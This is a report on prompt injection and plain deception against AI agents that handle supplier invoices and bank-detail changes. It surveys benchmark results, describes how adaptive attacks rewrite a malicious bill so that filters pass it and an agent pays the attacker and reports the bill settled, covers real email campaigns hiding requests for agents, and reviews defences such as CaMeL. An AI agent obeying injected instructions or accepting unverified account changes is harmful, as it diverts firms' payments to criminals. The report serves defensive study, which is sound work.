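| AP2 test build, 2026 | A merchant's product listing or an ordinary user's access | Agent favoured the wrong product or exposed another user's data | None |

Only Barracuda's exercise ended with a redirected payment, which was simulated. It was also the only one that required a hijacked account, and the only one in which the manipulation did not target the assistant. An intruder who already controls the chief executive's mailbox can attempt this fraud without an assistant.

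The 2024 attack on Copilot is closest to payment redirection by an outsider, because it showed a false account number to someone who might use it. Like the phishing message in the European bank's app, it only misled a person, who still had to act. The flaw in the business bank's assistant went further by letting outside code act within the customer's session, but the bank's multi-factor authentication was still a barrier to theft.

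None of these researchers sent an ordinary email with false bank details to an agent that could edit a vendor master file. The invented firm would face that situation if it connected an agent to its mailbox and supplier records.

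## How often do such attacks succeed in controlled tests?

Researchers measure how often attacks succeed by using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks and attacks that can be run many times under the same conditions. In recent benchmarks, success rates range from zero to more than 60%, depending on the model, the defence and whether the attacker can adjust the attack. These rates are for prompt injection, so they are weaker evidence about plain deception, which is how payment redirection fraud usually works.

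### How a benchmark measures an attack

A benchmark gives the agent a legitimate task, such as paying a bill, and plants an attack in the material the agent has to read. Software then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending money to a particular account. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent did.

An agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also report the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. A good defence lowers the attack success rate and leaves the agent about as useful as before.

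AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is one of the most widely used benchmarks of this kind. The agent works through a whole task with simulated tools, and its actions change the simulated accounts and files. Some older benchmarks only scored an agent's response to prepared text.

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent is a personal assistant with access to its user's bank account. It pays bills, sends refunds, schedules regular payments and updates the user's details. Pairing each of the 16 honest tasks with each of the nine attacker goals gives 144 test cases.

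One of the tasks resembles invoice fraud. The user asks the agent to pay a bill for December 2023, and the bill contains the attack. The user doesn't give the amount or the payee, so the agent has to take both from a document that an outsider may have written. An accounts payable agent has the same problem with an invoice from a new supplier. For an existing supplier, it can use the account number in the vendor master file, as long as nobody has corrupted that record.

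### Fixed and adaptive attacks

AgentDojo's built-in attack has fixed wording that its developers wrote by hand. A defence can stop it by recognising that wording, but this would not help much against an attacker who rewrites the attack. The same problem affects prompt injection research more widely. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 14 used automated methods to search for better attacks, but researchers still tested defences mainly against hand-written ones.

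In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) kept AgentDojo's tasks but had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, revise the attack over six rounds to measure how much difference this makes. The simulated attacker learns only how many times each version succeeded. It doesn't know which defence is in use, if any, or what the user will ask the agent to do. Ma and colleagues consider this realistic for payment theft, because a thief can't see failed attempts but can count the payments that arrive.

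They tested five fairly small models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used 389 test cases from AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack (workplace chat) tasks. They left out the workspace tasks, which include handling email, because the documents were too long for the agents. In a preliminary run, the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's goal in 52.9% of the workspace cases.

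Of the ten defences, some add warnings or markers to the prompt, others filter suspicious text before the agent reads it, and the rest restrict what the agent can do. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on the banking tasks.

| Defence | Type | Honest tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 56% | 64% | 67% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 56% | 51% | 54% |
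| Spotlighting | Prompt | 50% | 62% | 57% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 56% | 64% | 61% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 56% | 0% | 56% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 50% | 6% | 22% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 56% | 22% | 40% |
| Progent | Restriction | 50% | 8% | 10% |
| DRIFT | Restriction | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| ROPE | Restriction | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| CaMeL | Restriction | 44% | 0% | 0% |

The PIGuard filter is the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. It stopped every fixed attack on the banking tasks with all five models. When the attack could adapt, it succeeded in 81 of the 144 cases on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 97 when there was no defence, so PIGuard gave only slight protection on that model. On the other four models, success rates with PIGuard rose from zero to between 0.7% and 9.0%.

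The December bill shows how the adaptive attack got through. PIGuard checks each sentence and removes those that look like injected instructions. The fixed version of the bill contained a message to the agent, written as if it came from the user, and PIGuard removed nearly all of it. The adaptive version looked like a normal bill that listed the attacker's account, and nothing in it read as an order to the agent. PIGuard left it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

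The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded in 67% of the banking cases on GPT-4o-mini, 24% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on Claude Haiku 4.5. But a more capable model was not always safer. With PIGuard as the defence, Ma and colleagues found that the attack succeeded in 13% of the banking cases on DeepSeek-v4-Pro and 9% on the smaller DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

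### What the defences cost

CaMeL stopped every attack on the banking tasks with every model it protected, but the agents then completed only 38% to 44% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 44% to 94% without a defence. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, from 94% to 38%. ROPE also stopped every banking attack on that model, which still completed 81% of the legitimate tasks.

How much a defence interferes with honest tasks also depends on the type of task. Across all three groups of tasks combined, PIGuard reduced the share of honest tasks completed by between a quarter and a half because it removed text that the agents needed, mostly in the travel and Slack tasks. In banking, none of the five models completed fewer honest tasks with PIGuard than without it. The banking percentages are rough because there were only 16 tasks, so a single task changes the result by more than six percentage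 points.

Results on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. Ma and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. The defence Progent had only slightly reduced the share of legitimate tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed in AgentDojo, but in AgentDyn it reduced that share from 47% to 7%. A firm would therefore have to test a defence on its own invoices to find out whether the agent can still process them.

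### Vague requests are riskier

Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left for the agent to work out. Against GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details. The rate was 31% when the agent had to find details such as the amount or payee in a document, and 54% when the document determined the action itself, such as when the user asked the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

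The request "Pay this invoice" belongs in the middle group, while a general request to deal with the inbox belongs in the riskiest one. This supports OpenAI's advice to avoid such general requests. The 54% is imprecise, though, because only four of the 57 AgentDojo tasks in the experiment were in the riskiest group, and they produced 24 test cases.

The difference was much smaller for defences that restrict the agent's actions. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack succeeded in at most 11% of cases in any of the three groups. Making a payment order look like an ordinary bill does not help the attacker if the defence forbids the payment.

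All of these figures come from single runs, so Ma and colleagues rely only on large differences. Their adaptive rates are probably lower than a real attacker could achieve, because the system had to produce new wording even when the original worked better, while a real attacker would use whichever worked. This requirement is why the adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one.

Attackers with more resources could succeed more often. In a 2026 study that Ma and colleagues discuss, Nasr and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of the defence, ample computing power and help from human experts. The attackers broke most of the prompt-based and filter-based defences in more than 90% of cases. Few fraudsters would have that much help against a particular firm, so the result is better read as a worst case.

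### Results for the leading models

The main source for larger and newer models is the system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests that the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers.

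Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions it had held, in which people tried to hijack AI agents. It chose attacks that worked on several models and arranged them in 37 scenarios. The attackers try to make the agent take harmful actions that can't be undone, including making unintended financial transactions, stealing private data and destroying data. Anthropic reports that the chance of an attacker succeeding at least once against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15.

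After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used software tools directly. The 0.0% figure is the most relevant to an agent that updates supplier records through a direct connection to the accounting program. If the agent signs in to an accounting website and clicks through the pages, the 4.1% figure is more relevant.

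Other developers' models did much worse. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic says these models may or may not have had extra safeguards during the test, so the comparison may not be exact.

The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, so the company's products may be safer than these figures suggest. The models had Anthropic's ordinary safety filters, which passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs but made no clear difference to the results. One attack succeeded in 1,653 runs on Opus 4.8, and four succeeded in 5,471 runs on Fable 5.1.

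The more important limitation is that the test used a fixed set of attacks, none of them developed against Fable 5.1. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because models usually do worse against attacks tailored to them. That makes the comparison fairer, but a criminal could tailor an attack to Fable 5.1. The system card warns that fixed benchmarks "can provide a false sense of security" and describes separate adaptive tests for coding and computer use.

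*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, a predecessor of the GPT-6.2 models released in November. The model was 99.99% robust against attacks that came directly from the person using it. It was 97.13% robust against indirect attacks, which come from outside content such as a web page or email, so it failed nearly three times in 100. An agent that reads invoices is exposed mainly to indirect attacks. OpenAI's figures are robustness scores and Anthropic's are success rates after a set number of attempts, so they don't show which company's model is safer.

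### Does a small risk add up?

A criminal can send more than one email. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. Each attempt fails with probability 0.995, so all 200 fail with probability 0.995^200, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

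Real attempts are not independent, as Anthropic's results show. The last column of this table applies the same formula to each model's rate for a single attempt.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts. Rounding could explain the gap for Fable 5.1, since five successes in 7,124 runs is about 0.07% rather than 0.1%, but not for the other two.

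The gap can be much larger over more attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have about a 79% chance of at least one success, but in the test that chance reached 78.6% only after 200 attempts. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

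Attempts on the same agent tend to succeed or fail together because its model, instructions and task stay the same. In an extreme case, one firm in 200 might have an agent that always accepts a certain false email, while the other 199 have agents that never do. The average success rate would be 0.5%. A criminal who sent the email 200 times to one randomly chosen firm would still have only a 0.5% chance of success, but one who sent it once to each of the 200 firms would be certain to reach the vulnerable one.

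Mass mailings like the ServiceNow campaign work in the second way, so a low success rate per email is less reassuring for a whole industry than for one firm. If all 200 firms used identical agents, the average number of losses could be the same, but the losses would happen all at once.

An attacker who learns from each failure improves the next attempt, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment, which can raise the odds of success over time. Repeated attempts can also lower the odds by giving the firm more chances to notice the attack and block the sender. The 63% is therefore a good reason not to dismiss a small risk, but it is not a forecast for any particular firm.

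### Evidence on plain deception

AutoDojo and the Gray Swan benchmark measure prompt injection, and neither gives a separate rate for plain deception. The closest case is the adaptive December bill, which the user had asked the agent to pay. It worked by giving false payment details, much as a criminal would deceive a clerk.

The bill was still unusual. It was for only 0.01, and it asked for information that no supplier would need, because the attacker's goal was to receive a payment with a personal detail about the user in the reference. The case is also a single run on GPT-4o-mini, an old model that was the most vulnerable of the five. It shows that an agent can pay a false bill that contains no obvious commands, but not how often a current agent would do so.

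Litvak tested phishing emails, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested emails that falsely claimed authority, and both reported success rates. Neither study tested requests to change a supplier's bank details, so applying those rates to payment redirection would be guesswork.

According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 5, but in a separate automated audit the same underlying model accepted "unverifiable claims of authorization" somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The audit covered the model's behaviour broadly and did not focus on emails from suppliers. Even so, the results suggest that a model can become better at ignoring injected instructions without becoming more sceptical of what people tell it. A firm that chooses an agent for its low rate of successful injections may therefore still get one that accepts a false change of bank details.

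### What the tests leave out

AgentDojo's banking assistant can send money by itself. The benchmark has no vendor master file, no second employee to approve a payment and no supplier to call. An attack counts as successful when the agent makes the transfer. At the invented firm, the same mistake might only produce a proposed change to the supplier's record, which an employee could reject after phoning the supplier. The attack success rate therefore overstates the chance of losing money for a firm with working controls. It is a better guide to that risk for a firm that lets its agent pay new accounts unsupervised.

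In other respects, the tests may make attacks harder than they are in practice. AutoDojo's attacker could change a document only by adding text at certain points. A criminal who has hijacked a supplier's mailbox writes the whole email and can send it within an existing conversation about a real debt.

The tasks also differ from accounts payable work, where an agent often has to decide what to do from what it reads, for example when a supplier disputes a bill. Wang and colleagues criticise benchmarks for concentrating on tasks that don't require such decisions. They argue that this favours defences that simply block outside content, because the tests don't show how much useful work those defences prevent. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, for example, the user named the action in 53 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks.

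Some newer tests are closer to office work. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. These are serious risks for a finance department, but they differ from payment redirection, in which an attacker persuades the department to pay a real debt into the wrong account.

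A direct test of payment redirection would need genuine requests to change bank details as well as fraudulent ones, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by rejecting every request. The test would also need a simulated supplier that the agent or an employee could call. Researchers could then measure how often the agent asked for a callback before changing the record, and how often money still reached the wrong account after the firm's usual checks.

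## Has this been seen in real email?

Attackers have begun to put text aimed at AI agents in real email. In October 2026, Sublime Security found fake invoices that contained a hidden request to any agent reading them. But most of the hidden text that security companies have found in email targets spam and phishing filters. Their reports don't identify a firm that lost money because its agent believed or obeyed an email.

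### An invoice with a request for the agent

Sublime observed the campaign on 22 October and published its findings four days later. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes them in detail. Most of the emails went to financial controllers, the managers who oversee a company's accounts. The attacker posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's company and sent an invoice for about $88,000, supposedly from a North American cybersecurity company. A fake reply chain made it look as if the purchase had already been discussed, and a 10% discount that was about to expire pressed the controller to act quickly.

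All of this resembles the ServiceNow campaign that Microsoft detected in August, which targeted people. The new element was a hidden request for an AI agent to forward the email, with its PDF unchanged, to an apparent accounts payable address at the target's own company. The attacker did not ask the agent to pay anyone or change a bank account.

Forwarding the email is a small request, but it could help the fraud a good deal. Trent points out that it could put the invoice into an automated intake process or in front of an employee who expects such messages. The forwarded email would also come from the controller, a colleague with authority over payments, so a clerk might take it as approval.

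Suppose the invented firm's controller has an agent that can forward mail, and accounts payable uses Microsoft's Payables Agent. The forwarded email, with its PDF, is the kind of input the Payables Agent processes. The attacker's email would then be in the queue and come from a trusted sender, but an employee would still have to approve the new supplier and the draft before any payment. This is an inference from how the products work, and Trent reports no such case.

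Sublime tried the email on several models. Some responses left out the hidden request, some included it in a summary, and some identified the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent doesn't name the models or say how many responded in each way, and mentions none that forwarded the email. A model that left out the request may have ignored it or never received it, because some software removes hidden characters before the model reads a message. The summaries also don't show what an agent with a forwarding tool would do.

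The size of the campaign is unclear too, since Trent doesn't say how many emails the attackers sent or how many companies they targeted. Trent considers this kind of attack experimental and expects it to spread as firms let more agents act on their email.

Sublime has a commercial interest in the subject. Its product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, calls injection by email "a fairly new attack type". A company post listed there, dated 21 October, promotes stopping such attacks so that customers can safely use agents in the inbox. Sublime observed the campaign the next day. The timing doesn't cast doubt on the emails, which Trent describes in specific detail, but the company had good reason to look for them and to publicise what it found.

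### A false priority in a summary

Two weeks earlier, Barracuda had described an attack closer to payment redirection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an invoice email contained hidden text intended to make an AI summary list a change of vendor payment details as a priority. An employee who trusted the summary might then wire money to the attacker.

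It is unclear whether Barracuda captured this email or made it up to illustrate the technique. Mascellino lists it among "real-world examples" but gives no date, recipient or outcome. The same list includes a CV with hidden text asking an AI screening tool for a perfect score, and web documentation that could make a coding assistant add malicious code. Without a sample or a date, the invoice email is better evidence that Barracuda considers the attack realistic than that a criminal has tried it.

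Barracuda analysed one real campaign in the same research, but it did not involve suppliers' bank details. The sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on sender reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment that led to malware or the theft of login details. If the recipient overlooked the email, its hidden text might lead an AI assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no test of whether the hidden text had this effect on assistants.

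Such claims go back at least to July 2025, when Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported that the company's analysts had found malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. The campaign Sublime found in October 2026 is more informative because its hidden request fits a particular step in handling invoices.

### Most hidden text targets filters

Sublime itself had given a much less dramatic picture in June. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote that "almost all" the prompt injection the company was seeing tried to make AI security tools classify malicious emails as harmless. Their main example was a campaign to steal passwords. The emails came from hijacked business accounts, had subject lines about payments, and contained hidden text aimed at the AI system that scans incoming mail. Scholten and Filar contrasted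 such attacks with "futuristic situations where agents click links on their own".

Sublime's own findings had changed by the October campaign four months later, but perhaps not by much. Scholten and Filar gave no numbers, and even with one campaign against agents, filter evasion could still make up almost all injection in email.

SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email from 6 September 2025 that claimed to deliver an invoice from Booking.com. The security company StrongestLayer found hidden text in it, written to persuade an AI scanner that the message was harmless. If that had worked, the email would have reached a human victim, so an invoice theme doesn't show that an attacker was targeting a payment agent.

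Some of what vendors call prompt injection contains no instructions. In May 2026, Sublime Security described a phishing email with hidden text copied from an unrelated newsletter that filters had previously let through. The copied text makes the message look more like harmless mail. Sublime thought this could sway an AI filter if the email had few other signs of fraud, but its own system flagged the email. Luke Wescott, a Sublime engineer, told IT Brew that the attackers were "poking the bear a little bit" to find out what they could get away with.

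This broad use of the term can make large counts misleading. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails with extra text intended to manipulate AI-powered email security. Those emails were attempts to get past a filter, so the count is almost no evidence of how often criminals try to give orders to an agent.

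TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* reports that a researcher found text closely resembling instructions to an AI system in a Gmail phishing campaign. The researcher thought prompt injection was the likely explanation but could not rule out meaningless filler or a deliberate false trail.

### What Microsoft found when it searched

The largest public search for hidden instructions in email mostly found spam. While developing protection against prompt injection, Microsoft (2026) searched for messages containing a type of hidden character that AI security researchers had made famous. After Microsoft removed some false alarms, most of the remaining hits were harmless messages from mail security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding or testing examples.

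The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday totals reached 2.37 million later that month, fell by roughly 80% by late March, and dropped sharply again after 15 May. The emails almost stopped at weekends, which Microsoft considers typical of scheduled bulk mailing.

Microsoft's researchers read a sample of the messages and found phishing emails that offered business loans and lines of credit, with no instructions to an AI system. The attacker had used the hidden characters to stop filters from recognising financial words. Someone looking only at the totals could have mistaken this for an enormous attack on AI agents. About 96% of the matching messages came from finance-themed domains in this one campaign, and most of the rest came from unrelated mail security systems and personal mailbox providers. The trick seems to have achieved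 little against Microsoft, whose other defences flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the hidden characters.

This is good evidence that hidden content alone is a poor measure of attacks on agents, but weaker evidence that such attacks are rare, because Microsoft read only a sample and a handful of real injections would be easy to miss among millions of loan offers. The search also covered only one way of hiding text, and its published daily figures end in June. According to Trent, the attacker in Sublime's October campaign used the same type of character to hide an instruction, so a search today could find both uses.

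### Payment instructions on websites

Criminals also hide instructions on web pages that AI agents may read. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. The attackers built websites with hidden text meant to make agents send payments or trust fake sites.

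The entry's summary mentions "financial losses", which would make this the most serious case so far, but it names no victim and gives no amount. The OECD also labels the summary as AI-generated. A website that asks agents for money is evidence of an attempt, but confirming a theft would require evidence of a payment, such as a bank record or an agent's log.

A web attack also requires the agent to visit the page, while an email arrives without any action by the recipient. An attacker could combine the two in accounts payable if an agent looks up a supplier online to check an email about new bank details. A fake site could then appear to confirm the false account number. This is an inference, and the OECD's summary does not mention supplier payments.

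### Has anyone lost money?

None of these reports names an organisation that lost money because an email deceived its agent. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) described prompt injection as an emerging threat with only a handful of confirmed victims. That description covers all prompt injection, so it doesn't show that any of those victims lost a payment.

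The $247,500 diversion that Barracuda describes was part of the staged exercise in which an intruder used Copilot to deceive people. Readers could easily mistake it for a confirmed loss, because Barracuda narrates it much like a real theft, including how the attackers intercepted the finance team's reply to the chief executive. Technology Decisions' *AI-enabled email accounts can be an insider threat* calls it a proof of concept. Even a real case of this kind would not be a loss caused by a deceived agent.

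Email security companies are in a poor position to find such losses because they see messages as they arrive. They usually block the attacks they detect, which prevents a loss, and their figures don't include the attacks they miss. The defrauded firm, its bank and the agent's developer could know more about what happened next. But even if the firm reported its loss, the FBI's categories would not separate it from one caused by a deceived clerk.

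Most of the observers also sell protection against the attacks they describe, which is a reason to be careful with their predictions and with examples that lack a date or a sample. Their more modest findings deserve more trust. Microsoft had a new injection filter to promote, yet it reported that its search had found ordinary phishing. Sublime said in June that attacks on agents were mostly still in the future.

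Some criminals seem to expect this to change. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the email security company Proofpoint found people on closed criminal forums developing injection tools and selling them by subscription. But advertising a tool doesn't show that it works or that anyone has stolen money with it.

Searches for hidden text can't find deception written in visible text. A security company that intercepted Tuesday's email to the invented firm would record it as an ordinary BEC attempt. Agents may therefore have already accepted false bank details without anyone outside the firm recognising the case as new. These reports contain no evidence that this has happened, but the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't. To identify such a case, an investigator would need the agent's record of what it read and changed.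 A firm that checks only who approved the new account number may conclude that a clerk made the mistake.

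## Which controls still work when an agent reads the mail?

The most dependable control against payment redirection fraud is to have someone confirm a new account number with the supplier before it enters the vendor master file, whether an agent or a clerk reads the mail. Controls that act earlier, on the message or the model, mostly address prompt injection. They reduce the number of attacks that reach the accounts, but most of them can miss an email that falsely says a supplier has changed banks.

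### Filtering and cleaning the message

Ordinary mail filters that catch forged senders and lookalike domains protect agents as well as people. Mascellino reports that Barracuda recommends further steps against text aimed at AI systems, including removing hidden elements and invisible characters before a message reaches the model and looking for language that tries to override the model's instructions.

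Removing hidden content is more reliable than searching for suspicious wording, because the software doesn't have to judge what the text means. An invoice also loses little without text that no human reader could see. But removing hidden content doesn't stop instructions in visible text. Searching for suspicious wording can also fail, since reworded attacks got past several filters in tests by Ma and colleagues.

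Accounting software can also flag suspicious invoices. Sage Intacct's *2026 R3 po automation anomaly detection* (2026) describes flags for unusual amounts and for supplier email addresses that the system doesn't recognise. At the invented firm, the address flag could expose an invoice from a lookalike address, but not one from the supplier's hijacked mailbox. Someone also has to notice the flag, because it doesn't stop anyone from posting the invoice, and the column that shows flags is missing from the default view.

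### Training the model

Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on agents that handle cryptocurrency. They trained an open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of attacks that plant false entries in the stored history an agent consults before acting. The training cut the success rate of 121 test attacks from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the trained model completed 87.1% of the legitimate tasks, slightly more than before. Each task took a single step, so the result may not hold for longer work such as processing a mailbox.

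The attack on stored history matters for supplier payments too. An agent that noted on Tuesday that the supplier had changed banks might treat its note as fact on Friday. This is an inference from the cryptocurrency tests. As a simple precaution, the agent should read account numbers from the vendor master file every time and never from its notes.

Training is expensive, and developers have to repeat it as attacks change, according to *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025). Engineers who build on another company's model can still benefit, because that company can do the training for all its customers, although *A2AS* claims otherwise. But those customers have to take the result largely on trust. Automated attack tools are only a partial check. In *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), four of these tools together produced violations in 18 of 46 test scenarios. The agents may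 have resisted the attacks in the other 28, or the tools may have missed the weakness.

### Keeping the reader away from the tools

Developers can also design the system so that a misled model can do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) is based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

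In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads every file and also sends the email, an instruction in a single file could make it send out other documents. In the safer design, a separate model reads each file and may answer only whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can then do no more than cause the model to class it as an invoice.

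The invented firm could divide the work in a similar way. A reading model with no tools receives Tuesday's email and returns four fields: the supplier's reference, the invoice number, the amount and the account number. Ordinary software checks the form of each field, such as whether the account number contains only digits, and discards everything else. A second model, which can use the accounting program, receives only these fields. An injected instruction might still cause the reading model to make errors, but the model can't pass the instruction on because none of the fields allows free text.

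A looser design, called plan-then-execute, makes the agent commit to a list of actions before it reads anything from outside. Text in an email then can't add an action, but it can still change the details of an action already on the list.

A firm can also revoke some of an agent's tools before the agent reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to compare 25 small example agents. Under the proof's assumptions, revoking the tools that an injection could misuse prevents additional leaks of the user's data if it happens no later than the agent's first reading of untrusted text. If it happens later, the agent can act on an injected instruction in the meantime. The proofs cover leaks and exclude hijacked payments, so applying them here is an inference, but they suggest that a firm should remove an agent's power to edit supplier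 records before it opens the mailbox, rather than waiting until it finds something odd there.

### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a reader without tools with a record of where each piece of data originated. Using the account of it in Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), *CaMeLoT*, the firm's $48,000 case would run like this:

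1. An employee asks the agent to deal with the supplier's email. A "privileged" model sees this request but not the email, and writes a short program: read the message, extract the bank details, update the supplier's record.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the account number.
3. The interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs the program, stores the number with a tag showing that it came from an outside email.
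4. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter applies the firm's policy for that tool. The policy examines the data and its tags, and allows or refuses the action.

What CaMeL can stop depends on its policy. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the agent may never send money if the recipient or the amount is "tainted", meaning that it came from an untrusted source. If the firm applied the same rule to supplier records, Tuesday's account number could not get into the vendor master file, whether it came from an injected instruction or a plain lie. CaMeL can therefore stop plain deception as well as injection, which the simpler reader cannot do.

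The control refuses every account number that arrives by email. In the proof by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described earlier, the agent accepts an unverifiable change with probability *p*, and this rule sets *p* to zero. This blocks all fraudulent changes, but it also holds up honest ones until somebody confirms them another way.

The rule on amounts is also awkward, because the amount to pay normally comes from the invoice. The firm could instead take the $48,000 from its own purchase order and warehouse receipt, and the account from its vendor master file. The agent would use the email only to identify the order. This would work better for suppliers with purchase orders than for those without, such as a law firm that bills by the hour.

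Strict policies can block legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no attack present, and both CaMeL and their own extension of it blocked six of them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) states that CaMeL maintains "comparable task performance", which overstates its performance on banking tasks. Neelou and colleagues add that CaMeL takes extra time and computing, and that developers may have to restructure the application around it.

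The extension, CaMeLoT, checks the agent's whole program before any of it runs, so a policy can require one step to come before another. In one test, a user asked an agent to isolate a possibly compromised computer from the network and to skip the usual approval because time was short. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. A firm could write a similar rule that forbids any change of bank details until a callback record exists. The rule would hold even when a hurried employee asks the agent to ignore it, provided the agent cannot create the callback record itself.

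### A correctly copied number can still be false

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may influence the details of an action even when the action is fixed. Dongol likewise notes that when the planning model never sees untrusted text, an injection can only corrupt an answer. That is a large improvement for many tasks, but one wrong answer is enough for payment redirection fraud to succeed.

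In plain deception, the model reads the email correctly. A better model would copy the same account number, and a second model asked to check the first would find that number in the email too. The email doesn't show whether the account belongs to the supplier, so no model can establish that by reading it.

The firm has to confirm the payment details with someone who knows them, through a callback to the supplier or a payee name check. An agent may be able to start either one, but it shouldn't treat the email, or its own summary of the email, as confirmation.

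### Limits on what the agent may do

A firm can remove much of the danger by limiting what the agent can do. The most valuable limit is to block all agents from changing bank details in the vendor master file. An agent can still collect the request, find the supplier's record and prepare a proposed change, but the software accepts the change only from an authorised employee.

Some sellers of payables software recommend dividing the work this way. According to Tipalti's *AI in Accounts Payable*, the AI reads and sorts data, but final approval, the release of payments and any change to the vendor master file need human sign-off. ProcureDesk advises automating data extraction but leaving bank changes and the final release of payments to people, "no matter how capable the agent is". These vendor recommendations are not evidence that the division reduces losses.

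Vendors differ on what they let an AI agent do, though. SAP lists "supplier bank account verification and activation" among the uses of its AI assistant for payables. That could be safe if the assistant only gathers evidence for a person, or if a bank verifies the account. A firm that buys such a product needs to find out what evidence is enough to activate an account.

A second restriction allows payments only to accounts that the firm has already verified. Patlan and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved addresses for their cryptocurrency agents, and a well-kept vendor master file can serve the same purpose for a business. They warn that such a list is inconvenient for anyone who often pays new recipients and offers no protection if an attacker can change it. Permission to edit the list therefore matters more than permission to pay from it. Eftsure, which sells verification services,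 argues for checking each payment independently of the person or agent that started it. This would catch a false account number that entered the file before the firm tightened its rules.

Payment caps limit the damage but do little to identify a fraud. If the invented firm let its agent release payments of up to $5,000, the $48,000 payment would wait for a person to approve it, but a $4,000 payment to the same false account would go through. A cap is more useful when it covers the total sent to a newly changed account over its first few weeks, because that limits the loss from a mistake nobody has noticed yet.

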